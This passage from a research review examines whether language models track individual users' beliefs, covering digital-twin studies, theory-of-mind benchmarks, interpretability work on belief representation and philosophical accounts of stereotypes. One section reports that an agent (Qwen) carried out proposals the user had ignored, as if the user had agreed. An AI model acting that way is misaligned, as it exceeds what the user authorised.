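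No study has given Park's and Peng's questions to the same twins, so the explanation from relatedness is an inference. If it is correct, Park's interviews should add little on most of Peng's outcomes, and Peng's records should add more on questions from the same areas as the records. Peng's data are public, but Park's interviews are private, so outsiders can't easily run the first test. After designing the study and collecting the data, Park and two coauthors founded a company that develops simulations of people.

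### Sounding like someone and judging like them

Digital twins can also be tested in conversation, with people who know the person as judges. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had 20 friends and colleagues of one of the authors chat with two hidden participants and decide which one was the author. One participant was a system that imitated the author and had access to ten years of the author's messages. The judges chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, and chose the system over a friend imitating the author in 7 of 10.

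Neither result differs significantly from chance. The friends' 13 correct choices out of 20 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The chats were also about invented emergencies, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged personal questions. Imitating someone well under these conditions requires a convincing style, but not knowledge of what the person believes or wants.

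For *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AI twins of 710 people who had taken part in recorded video calls with strangers. They gave each twin the person's age, sex, education, personality scores and excerpts from their other calls. The twins of two people then held a simulated first conversation, and each twin rated how much it liked the other. The average of the two ratings correlated at 0.277 with how much the real pair had liked each other, compared with 0.242 for a prediction from questionnaires alone.

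The twins were much worse at predicting which of the two people had liked the other more. They were right for only 53% to 54% of pairs, close to chance. Training the twins to sound more like their owners did not improve the predictions. In a later exploratory test, it made them worse, partly because those twins often repeated whole sentences. When given its owner's average past rating, a twin relied on that number instead of weighing it against the conversation. A twin can hold a realistic conversation without reproducing its owner's opinion of the other person.

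### From simulation on request to an ordinary chat

In all of these studies, the prompt includes a description of a person and an instruction to act as them. In an ordinary chat, the user asks for help with something else, and nobody tells the model to predict anything about the user.

Park's results show that a current model can use facts about a person to depart from the answer their demographics suggest, and that it is usually right to do so. So if the same model treats a user as a typical member of a group despite having relevant facts in the conversation, the reason is probably not a general inability to use such facts.

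But a model may not use this ability unless prompted to. In Qiu and colleagues' flight experiments, Gemma could report more about a user's preferences than it applied in its recommendations. A frontier model might likewise predict a user's opinions well when asked but not account for them in its ordinary replies.

Simulation scores also don't show that a model keeps an estimate of the person. The model simulating each of Park's participants received the interview again with every set of questions, so it could find or work out each answer when needed. Testing whether a model forms an estimate unprompted, before anyone asks about the user, requires reading its activations or observing how its answers to ordinary requests change.

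Chats also contain different information from interviews. The shortened interviews suggest that 1,300 words can be enough, but those words covered many parts of a person's life. Someone who spends 1,300 words on a database error may reveal a lot about their technical knowledge and nothing about their politics. If the explanation from relatedness is right, a chat model's knowledge of its user should be detailed on the subjects they have discussed and close to a group average elsewhere.

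Poor simulation is therefore weak evidence against the idea that a chat model represents its individual user. The model could keep track of a user's two server restarts and avoid suggesting another restart, yet be unable to predict that user's view of hiring algorithms.

A direct comparison would give the model the same facts when it simulates a person and when it helps her. Suppose a user asks for help with a letter closing her bank account and mentions that she no longer trusts banks. Later, she asks where to keep her emergency savings. Researchers could copy the conversation up to that point and ask the model to answer a survey question about confidence in banks as she would. If the simulated answer is right but the savings advice is the same as for a user who never mentioned distrust, the model can infer her attitude but doesn't use it to help her. If the advice changes to include credit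 unions, researchers would still need to check that the word "bank" in the letter wasn't enough to cause the change. They could do this with a user who closes her account only because she is moving abroad.

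## Whether the model tracks what this person knows and falsely believes

To predict a mistake someone makes because she missed one message, a model has to work out which information reached her and keep it separate from everything else it has read. It can't guess the mistake from a group label, as it can a common attitude like distrust of banks, and the facts in the conversation point to a different answer.

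Common false beliefs are a weaker test of whether a model tracks what a particular person believes. Many people think that humans use only 10% of their brains, so a model could attribute this belief to a user just because it is common. The most useful tests give one person a mistake that nobody could predict without following the conversation.

### A plan that changes while someone is away

Suppose Dana, Omar and Ruth agree in a group chat to meet at the station. Dana leaves the chat, and the other two move the meeting to the museum. Dana then rejoins and writes that she is setting off. If a model is given the whole chat, its answers should be that the meeting is at the museum, that Dana will go to the station, and that only Omar and Ruth know about the change.

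A model could get this one case right by following a crude rule, so researchers need to test several versions of the case. The last two columns show what two such rules would predict.

| Version | Where Dana will go | Rule: everyone knows the latest plan | Rule: anyone who left missed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana is away when the plan changes | Station | Museum | Station |
| Dana never leaves | Museum | Museum | Museum |
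| Dana is away, but Omar tells her when she returns | Museum | Museum | Station |
| Dana leaves and returns before the change | Museum | Museum | Station |

A model that relies on what people like Dana usually know has no basis for changing its answer between versions. It could still get three of the four versions right by always answering "museum", so a model should get credit only if it answers all four correctly. Swapping the two places in half of the chats would rule out a preference for either word.

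### Conversations in which people know different things

*FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is a test of this kind built from 256 small-talk conversations. In one, while Kailey is getting coffee, Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model reads the whole conversation and then answers six types of question. Two ask what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, once in free text and once with two options. The other four ask who could name the breed and who knows that it is a golden retriever, each once as a list and once as yes-or-no questions about each character. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) notes that FANToM also includes conversations where the others tell the returning character what they missed, as in the third version of Dana's chat.

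The main score counts a conversation only if the model gets every type of question right. Graduate students scored 87.5%. GPT-4 scored 12.3% in 2023, and at best 26.6% when it reasoned step by step. A small model that Kim and colleagues trained on other FANToM conversations reached 53.7%.

A recent rerun, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, sampled 174 question sets and had another language model grade the answers. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The remaining gap between the models and the students is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the students answered only 32 sets. Their true score could be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. Strict scores also fall quickly as the number of questions in a set grows. A model that got each of six questions right 94% of the time, with independent errors,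 would get all six right only 69% of the time (0.94⁶).

The models sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated what a character knew. Claude Opus 4.8 treated a character called Nathaniel as knowing a story about volunteering in Ecuador, although he had joined after someone told it. GPT-5.5 left a character off a list of people who knew something he had been there to hear, apparently because the text didn't explicitly state that he had taken it in. In at least one case, the benchmark's answer is doubtful. Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who leaves. Nina then arrives, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the benchmark, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know the tradition. The model answered that he believes she does, because he has mistaken her for Elena, which is at least as good an answer.

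Stereotype lookup can't explain scores above 60%, because who was in the room can't be inferred from the characters' groups. These models must be using what happened to each character. But many of the questions test ignorance rather than false belief. Kailey has no opinion about the breed, so a model can answer correctly by detecting that she was away. It doesn't have to keep an outdated fact for her alongside the current one, as it must for Dana.

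### From what someone knows to what they will do

In *SimpleToM* (2024), Gu, Tafjord and colleagues used 1,147 two-sentence stories to test models separately on recognizing what a person knows and predicting what the person will do. In one story, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked the model whether Mary is aware of the mold and whether she will pay or report the mold. They then told it that she paid and asked whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

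| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 92% | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 84% | 60% |

The first column is weak evidence because the main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the study, scored 92%, while the 3B version scored 62%. This suggests that a tendency to answer "no" accounts for some of these scores.

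The other columns are more informative because some scores are far below 50%. GPT-4o tended to judge Mary as if she had known about the mold. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbor sees her. GPT-4o's step-by-step answer predicted that the neighbor would keep a safe distance and call animal control, but did not address how the neighbor could know about the snake.

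Putting the model's own answer to the first question into the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting what people would do from 67% to 97%, and its score for judging whether this was reasonable from 25% to 84%. GPT-4o reached 83% and 42%. Claude could use the information but often didn't without the reminder, much as Gemma could report a traveler's preferences better than it applied them. But the reminder is also a hint that awareness matters, and a user's messages would not normally contain one.

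Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found the same pattern in small open models. Llama 3.1 8B recognized what people knew in 99.4% of the stories but predicted their behavior in only 28.9%. A reminder raised the behavior score to 63.2%. A few steps of training on a related, already answered question raised it to only 37.1%, but the reminder and the training together raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model such answered questions in the prompt, with neither training nor a reminder, raised it to 66.0%, but the model's score on whether the behavior was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Improving how a model uses a belief in one task may therefore not improve how it uses it in another. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the same model had scored 88%, 39% and 55% on the three questions, so the size of the gap also depends on how researchers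 obtain and score the answers.

Even a perfect score on SimpleToM would be little evidence of individualized modeling. The story about Mary, a shopper, includes nothing about her past, and any shopper would miss mold inside a sealed can, so a model only needs to know what shoppers can usually see. Researchers could make the story depend on what Mary in particular knows by adding a version in which another customer has just warned her about the mold.

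### When the mistaken person is the user

The characters in these tests are third parties. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) also tested beliefs that users state as their own in *Belief in the Machine*. They took 1,000 sentences, half true and half made false by changing a detail, and built 13,000 questions from them. In some, a user writes "I believe that" followed by one of the sentences, then asks whether the user believes it. In others, the believer is someone called James or Mary. The right answer is yes even when the sentence is false, because the question is about the belief.

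The journal version of the study, published in 2025, covers 24 models. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that the newer ones (GPT-4o and later) correctly attributed false beliefs to third parties 95% of the time but to the user only 62.6% of the time. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), older models were 15.5% less accurate on third parties' false beliefs than on their true ones, while newer models were only 1.6% less accurate. For beliefs stated by the user, the gap was 38.6% in older models and 34.3% in newer ones, so it shrank much less than the gap for third parties.

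James Zou, the study's senior author, concludes that language models don't have a good mental model of their users, but the failures may arise because developers train chat models to correct users' errors. The models didn't lack information, since the user's message contained the answer, and they often corrected the false statement instead of answering the question. DeepSeek-R1's results support this explanation. It attributed only 14.4% of false beliefs to the users who had stated them, yet it had one of the two highest average scores on SimpleToM.

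The wording of the question also matters. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6% when "Do I believe" became "Do I really believe". A person, too, might take "really" as an invitation to doubt the statement.

The low scores on this test show that researchers can't assume a model will treat a user's belief as it treats Mary's, even when the sentences are otherwise the same. High scores would not be evidence of an individualized model, because a model can score well by repeating the user's words.

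### What the user has agreed to

A model can also be wrong about what the user thinks they have both agreed on. *Frame of Reference* (2026) defines common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that build up between people as they talk. A proposal becomes part of the common ground only if the other person accepts it.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 160 scenarios for assistants that act on a user's behalf. In one, the assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches. The user agrees in one version of the history and moves on without answering in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. It scores a point only if it does both, so an assistant that always acts or always asks scores zero. A second measure uses proposals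 that the user accepted only for certain situations, and pairs a request within those limits with one outside them.

| What the agent received | Qwen: accepted or ignored | DeepSeek: accepted or ignored | Qwen: agreed limits | DeepSeek: agreed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 14% | 7% | 30% | 43% |
| Notes from the best memory system for that model | 23% | 23% | 32% | 38% |
| The assistant's proposals only | 9% | 7% | 17% | 12% |
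| Proposals and whether the user accepted them | 34% | 41% | 37% | 42% |
| The same, with instructions on how to act | 39% | 37% | 33% | 33% |

Flipping a coin to choose between acting and asking would get both cases right 25% of the time. Neither model beat 25% on the first measure when it had to work out from the history or notes whether the user had agreed. The same memory systems did much better on tests of remembering users. LangMem, for example, scored 75% on a test of changing preferences when paired with Qwen, but only 23% here.

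Adding information sometimes led to more mistakes. When the researchers added the content of the assistant's proposals to the notes of a memory system called Mem0, Qwen carried out 53% of the proposals the user had ignored, up from 26%. In those cases, Qwen acted as if the user had agreed to something that only the assistant had suggested.

The scores stayed low even when the agents received a clear statement of what the user had accepted. Much of the failure therefore comes from deciding how to use that information rather than from losing track of the user. Both models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-Flash, are small, fast versions, and a larger one might do better. The expected behavior is also partly a matter of judgment, and human annotators agreed with it 88% of the time.

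### Students' misconceptions and explanations that fit

A tutor needs to know what a student gets wrong and why. Suppose a student adds fractions by adding the tops and bottoms separately, so that 1/2 + 1/3 becomes 2/5. A tutor who understands this mistake can predict that the student will answer 3/7 for 1/4 + 2/3, although the right answer is 11/12.

*MalruleLib* (2026) tests whether models can predict the answers that a misconception leads to, and finds that they do this far worse than they solve the problems. They have trouble even when the prompt states the faulty rule, so the difficulty isn't only in identifying the misconception. Training that rewards correct answers may make it harder for models to follow a wrong procedure consistently. On new problems of the same form, some models predict the student's mistakes better than they solve the problems, perhaps because they can copy the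 pattern. A test therefore also needs problems of a different form.

*FoundationalASSIST* (2026) cites evidence that students learn more when their teachers can predict the most common wrong answers, which is knowledge about a group. The dataset is also used to test whether models can predict the exact answer a particular student gave. Guessing is right 41.3% of the time on this task because many questions have only two options. To show individualized modeling, a model would have to beat a rule that always predicts the most common answer.

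A student can have a misconception and still answer correctly, as when they simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Of the 20,964 real responses used in *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), only 1.6% combined a right answer with faulty reasoning. A detector that never reported such a misconception would be right about the other 98.4%, so high overall accuracy is almost no evidence that a detector can find them.

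*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for models that play students. The simulated student should switch to the right answer only if the teacher's feedback addresses the underlying misconception. The same standard could apply to a tutor's model of a real student. A tutor that tracked the mistake with fractions would expect the student to keep making it after being told "check your multiplication", but perhaps not after seeing a drawing of half a pizza and a third of a pizza.

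Research on fitting explanations to an audience often aims at groups. Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, identified the explanatory style and knowledge typical of a target group and steered a model's activations toward them. The resulting explanations fit the groups significantly better than those from prompting alone. This deliberate stereotype lookup may be useful, but a nurse with a statistics degree would get the explanation of a confidence interval meant for nurses.

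### Separate readings for the character and the reader

Behavioral tests can't show whether a model represents someone's belief or reaches the right answer in another way. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) looked for such representations in Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B by training linear probes on the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. The probes could read what a story's main character believed separately from what was true in the story.

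The researchers then edited the activations to see whether the answers changed. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, then sees a coworker swap it for almond milk. DeepSeek 7B wrongly answered that Noor believed the pitcher contained oat milk, but after the edit it answered almond milk. This is evidence that the model uses something related to the character's belief. The "self" in the title refers only to the viewpoint of a reader who knows everything in the story.

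The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes later work by Bortoletto and colleagues, who found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions represent beliefs better and more reliably. But a probe doesn't show how the model connects a belief to the right person.

### How a model binds a belief to a person

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced that connection in Llama 3 70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers found that the model answers in four steps:

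1. It marks each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup the second object and coffee the second drink.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the drink, which binds the three together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it carries their marks to the last token. Attention matches them with the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieves the mark "second drink".
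4. It uses this mark to find the word "coffee" and gives it as the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks, because the model returns to an earlier word for information it left there. This design makes sense because the model reads in one direction. It processes the story before the question, so it leaves labels that it can use later, whichever question follows.

The evidence comes from copying activations between two runs of the model. In a second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob follows with another drink. The correct answer to the same question is now "tea", the first drink. The researchers copy the activations at the last token from this story into the run on the original one. If those activations contain the word itself, the answer should change from "coffee" to "tea". If they contain only the mark "first drink", the model should look up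 the first drink in the original story and answer "beer".

Copying at any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer", and copying after layer 56 produced "tea". "Beer" is the stronger evidence because it isn't the right answer to the question in either story, so only a model that was using the order mark at those layers would be expected to give it.

When a story states that Bob can see what Carla does, a third lookback adds her actions to what the model attributes to him. The researchers copied activations from such a story into one where Bob couldn't see her. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing the activations only at the visibility sentence had no effect, nor did replacing them only at the question and answer tokens. Replacing both changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. One would expect this if the model has to match a label at one place with a copy at the other.

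Prakash and colleagues also analyzed Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 405B. Each main experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results show how it succeeds, but not how often or why it fails. The mechanism ties information to one particular character, as individualized modeling requires. But it isn't specific to minds, since keeping track of which drawer holds which tool would need similar labels.

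### One place for the value, another for whose view it is

In a follow-up, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested whether a model stores beliefs separately from facts. They used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," and found a small part of the activations that held the color. When they copied this part from another example, the answer changed to that example's color. The copying changed answers about the real cup roughly as strongly as answers about Anna's belief, so this "slot" doesn't record whether the color is a belief or a fact.

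A second part of the activations, at the end of the question, determines whether the model answers with Anna's color or the real one. Copying this part from another example switched the answer between the two, in either direction, without bringing in a color from that example. The researchers call it the router and found it in versions of Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2.

The model can fill the slot with a belief that the text states outright or one that it infers from what Anna saw, using the lookback that Prakash and colleagues described. In the models without instruction training, a direction learned from one kind of belief had 74% to 97% of its usual effect when applied to the other kind. Only inferred beliefs depended on what Anna could see, and changing what she could see flipped the answer in 99% of cases.

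If a user believes their website runs in Frankfurt when it actually runs in Dublin, a probe may find "Frankfurt" in the model's activations even if the model hasn't stored whose belief it is. Researchers would also need to show that the model uses Frankfurt to predict what the user will do and Dublin to look for the server.

*Mechanist* (2026) reports a somewhat different division, with separate attention heads for the model's own beliefs and for those of others. Adjusting these heads improved the answers of three small Pythia models by 15.3%, 8.8% and 3.5%, while hints in the prompt improved them by at most 3.1%. The two accounts may be compatible, since separate heads could read from shared storage. But all three Pythia models have under 3 billion parameters, and Steele and colleagues found that models began to answer questions about beliefs reliably only between 3 and 7 billion. Either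 the tasks differ in difficulty, or part of the mechanism forms before a model can use it reliably.

### Whether models have learned the test

Textbooks and websites contain many versions of the classic false-belief stories, so a model could have learned the answers. In one story, a character finds a bag labeled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 version by Ullman in which the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but failed altered ones like this.

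Later tests include controls against such shortcuts. The wrong answers to FANToM's free-text questions share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, so a model that relies on matching words tends to answer incorrectly. Steele and colleagues put two colors in each story and varied their order. In their most telling check, a model with 3 billion parameters answered questions about what one character thinks another believes. It scored 94% when the story mentioned only one color, which it could simply copy, but 28% when the story mentioned two.

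Larger models still succeed under these controls. The three models with 7 billion parameters worked out what a character had seen regardless of the order of events, and GPT-4o made no errors. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested 41 open models. According to Steele and colleagues' summary of the results, the larger ones were more sensitive to what a character could know. Memorizing stories therefore probably doesn't explain why larger models succeed on simple new ones. But the new stories vary little, and a model could have learned a general routine for stories about who saw what.

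Another objection is that many tests measure careful reading more than reasoning about beliefs. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) gives models a verified record of the events in a story and finds that their scores improve substantially. According to this argument, if such a record solves a benchmark, the benchmark mainly tests how well a model tracks events. That is a fair objection to calling it a test of belief reasoning, but it matters less for whether a model knows its user, because keeping an accurate record of what a person has seen and said is a large part of modeling that person as an individual.

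### From a character in a story to the person typing

Readers of a story are usually told who was present, but a model in a chat is seldom told what the user has seen. The user can read the whole visible conversation, unlike a story character who leaves the room and misses a change of plan. But the model and the user can still know different things, for instance when the model opens a file or receives a search result that the user hasn't seen, or when something happens to the user that they never mention. The model's own replies also change what the user believes.

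The ability to tie information to one person probably carries over from story characters to the user. In Prakash and colleagues' account, the model labels characters by the order in which they appear. These labels have no obvious connection to fiction, so they could work for "I" as well as for "Carla". This remains a guess, because their experiments and those of Steele and colleagues tracked named characters.

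A model that does well at tracking characters' beliefs doesn't necessarily track its user's, as the 32-point difference between beliefs attributed to third parties and to users shows. *MuSeToM* (2026) draws a similar distinction, citing an argument by Riemer and colleagues that a model may predict mental states well without adapting to the other party.

The lookback mechanism also suggests that researchers should probe for a person's belief at the point where it matters to the reply. If a model works out the belief only when a question calls for it, a probe applied to the user's earlier messages might find nothing, even though the model could answer correctly a moment later.

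Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete some original files because she thinks last night's backup worked. The assistant opens the log and finds that the backup failed. A warning alone wouldn't show that the assistant represents her false belief, because a model that reports every error it finds would give the same warning. A better test adds a second user who has read the log and copied the files by hand. An assistant that tracks what each user believes would warn the first user before deleting anything, and would have no reason to tell the second that the backup failed.

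## What the evidence implies for claims about theory of mind

In the failed-backup example, the assistant can warn the right user only if it combines what she believes with what she wants. A label such as "older adult" identifies her group but includes neither her belief nor her goal. Applying a demographic label alone is therefore not "mindreading", the philosophers' term for using theory of mind.

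### What a label lacks

*It's in your nature* (Andrews, 2008) quotes a textbook example in which we predict that Mary will skip a faculty meeting because she believes Fred will be there and she can't stand him. We can extend this example into a small test with two cases, one where Mary dislikes Fred but would otherwise attend, and another where she wants to talk to him and has no other reason to go.

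| | Mary can't stand Fred | Mary wants to talk to Fred |
|---|---|---|
| She believes he will be there | Stays away | Attends |
| She believes he won't be there | Attends | Stays away |

Neither row nor column is enough to predict what she does, and "faculty member" gives the same prediction in all four cases. To get them all right for the right reason, a model would need to do four things:

- attribute the belief to Mary in particular, so that it can attribute a different one to her colleague
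- keep her belief separate from its own information, for instance if it has read that Fred is ill
- use her belief and her goal together
- revise the right part on new evidence, so that when Mary hears Fred is ill, her belief changes and her dislike does not.

It is hard to test whether a language model separates what it knows from what a character believes. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) points out that models usually receive the entire conversation, so an answer may reflect what the model has read and not the character's belief. Both this paper and *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) require a test to rule out simpler processes that could produce the right answers.

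People don't fully separate their own knowledge from other people's beliefs either. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describe an experiment by Birch and Bloom (2007) in which adults predicted where a mistaken character would search for an object. Those who knew its true location gave that location too high a probability. A model that sometimes attributes its own knowledge to a user may therefore still have a theory of mind, even if a poor one.

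### Stereotypes in human mindreading

Human mindreading also relies on labels, and three philosophers have worked out what this means for the contrast between labeling and mindreading.

Westra argues in *Stereotypes, Theory of Mind, and the Action-Prediction Hierarchy* that stereotypes consist largely of character traits, and that people use these traits to work out what someone believes and wants. If a negotiator belongs to a group we think of as greedy, we may assume that they have a lasting desire for wealth and are therefore reluctant to give up shares, and so interpret their furrowed brow as reluctance rather than thought. Traits related to competence affect which beliefs we attribute to people. Mock jurors find the same testimony less credible from young children and elderly people than from other adults, and Westra takes this to mean that jurors more readily attribute false beliefs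 to those two groups.

Westra gives no formula, but the step from group to belief can be written as

P(belief | group) = Σ_trait P(belief | trait) × P(trait | group)

Suppose an observer thinks that 60% of older users and 20% of younger ones are inexperienced with computers. The observer also thinks that 50% of inexperienced users and 10% of experienced ones would assume that a failed backup had worked. (The figures are invented.) The observer should then put the chance of this false belief at 34% for an older user (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) and 18% for a younger one. If either user mentions having read the backup log, the estimate for that user should fall to nearly zero.

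On Westra's account, a failed prediction can lead the observer to change the attributed belief, the trait or even the stereotype. Observers may also dismiss the error as noise, especially if they don't expect to need an accurate picture of this person. On this view, stereotype lookup can be the first step of mindreading, provided the label leads to a belief that evidence can overturn rather than determining the answer directly.

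Spaulding's *Do You See What I See?* starts with two friends who disagreed about a video of Eric Garner's 2014 arrest, in which he died after an officer put him in a chokehold. One friend, a New York police officer, thought Garner was refusing to be arrested. The other, a radio producer, thought he was trying to reason with the police. They discussed it for four hours and still agreed on almost nothing. Spaulding argues that social categories affect which details people notice, and that people's goals affect how carefully they think about those details. They may deliberate when accuracy matters, but when they want a quick answer, they tend to stereotype people they see as different and project their own beliefs onto people they see as similar.

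A competent mindreader, then, models people as individuals in some situations and not in others. Spaulding's account also includes projection, an error that a search for stereotypes would miss. A model projects when it treats its user as knowing whatever the model knows, and it gets the individual wrong without using any group label.

Andrews separates labels from mindreading more sharply, arguing that attributing beliefs and desires is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting behavior. If we know that Fred believes there is a tiger in front of him and doesn't want to be eaten, we still can't tell whether he will run, back away or freeze. And a teacher can predict that a student will come to a make-up exam at three o'clock just from the student saying he would.

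Andrews doesn't accept that traits are shorthand for beliefs and desires. Children can talk about other people's beliefs at about three and a half, but don't use traits to predict behavior until elementary school. Andrews also cites a therapy that teaches autistic children to associate trait and mood words with typical behaviors. The children can then predict what a "happy" person will do, and Andrews thinks they do this without having learned a theory of beliefs and desires.

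On this account, a model that only looked up stereotypes would understand people in one of the ordinary human ways, but it would not be mindreading. In a post for The Brains Blog's *Pluralistic Folk Psychology*, Andrews suggests that people developed mindreading to explain behavior that traits, stereotypes and social norms fail to predict. *Introduction to Folk Psychology* (Andrews, Spaulding and Westra, 2020) gives an example from the philosopher Heidi Maibom that fits this suggestion. Diners can predict a waiter's behavior from his role alone, and need to consider his beliefs and desires only if he sits down and starts eating their food.

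Andrews, Westra and Spaulding agree that social understanding involves more than attributing beliefs. But Andrews wants to replace the standard theories, which hold that people understand each other mainly through beliefs and desires, while Westra and Spaulding want to extend them. Westra argues against the idea that stereotypes bypass mindreading, because stereotypes change which intentions people attribute to the same act, as in Sagar and Schofield's study of an ambiguous push. This is good evidence that stereotypes and mindreading interact in people, though some stereotyped predictions could still bypass beliefs.

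Whether group labels and belief attribution interact in a language model is an open empirical question. Researchers could steer a model's estimate of a user's age and ask the model what she believes about the backup, then repeat the test after she says she has read the log. If steering changed the attributed belief only before she mentioned the log, the model would be using the age label as Westra describes. If steering changed the model's advice but never the attributed belief, the label would be affecting the advice in some other way.

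### What success on belief tests means

The dispute about language models grew quickly in 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-old children. He argued that either such models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rejected both options. Besides a version with a transparent popcorn bag, Ullman tested one in which Sam fills the bag with popcorn herself and writes the misleading "chocolate" label. GPT-3.5 still gave an 87% probability that she believed it contained chocolate. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, the model gave a 99% probability to the basket.

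Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh a high average score. A machine that gets 100 small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorized answers. Ullman also argues that a test can be valid for children but not for machines, because we judge minds partly by the process behind an answer.

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira, Levy and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks and came to a similar conclusion. One model scored 96% on stories about moving shapes, but on a test of recognizing social blunders, the best model did worse than a rule that always gave the most common answer. Shapira and colleagues attribute the successes to shallow heuristics. The newest model in the study was an early version of GPT-4, so the results no longer show what current models can do, but the worry about shortcuts still applies to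 new tests.

The failures are also open to interpretation. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the transparent-container stories step by step and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognizes its contents. A model can lack that piece of common sense and still reason correctly about beliefs once it has the right facts.

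Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, add that people also do worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models did. They think much of the dispute comes from an ambiguity, because "the model has theory of mind" can mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

1. The model gives the same answers as people.
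2. It arrives at them by the same computation.
3. That computation uses a theory of how mental states cause actions, and works backward from actions to mental states.

Most positive findings support only claims about a model's answers, while most negative findings challenge claims about how it computes them. To illustrate the difference, Hu and colleagues imagine a robot that passes the mirror test of self-recognition without recognizing itself, because it follows the rule "if there is a red dot in view, raise an arm to the forehead". They recommend studying the computation, and they prefer open models that stay fixed, since a company can train a closed model on the examples it failed.

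Prakash and colleagues traced mechanisms inside a language model, called lookbacks, which show that the model can connect a belief to a particular character and use it to answer questions. This is more than a shallow heuristic, and it supports a representational account, on which the model has internal states that stand for what others believe. But lookbacks work forward from what a character saw or did to what she believes, so they are not evidence that the model can work backward from a character's actions to the beliefs and goals that led to them.

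It also seems wrong to require a language model to compute as people do before saying that it models its user. It could track the user's beliefs accurately by a method no person uses. And if Westra and Spaulding are right, a language model that computed as people do would rely on stereotypes too.

Functional accounts define theory of mind by what it enables a system to do. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes predicting what a partner will do ("literal" theory of mind) from adapting to that partner ("functional"). Neither requires an explicit model of the partner's mental states. In the paper's rock, paper, scissors experiment, models played 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play would average 1 point per round less than perfect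 play.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Points per round lost by its actual play | Points per round lost if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple program that learns from past rounds | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 70B predicted nearly every move but played almost as badly as a random player, which is a strong objection to any benchmark that only tests prediction. Adapting well to a partner, which the functional measure tests, is not enough to show mindreading either, because the best player (last row) was a simple program that attributed no beliefs or desires to anyone. A better test would use an opponent whose moves depend on a false belief. The language models tested are also several generations old.

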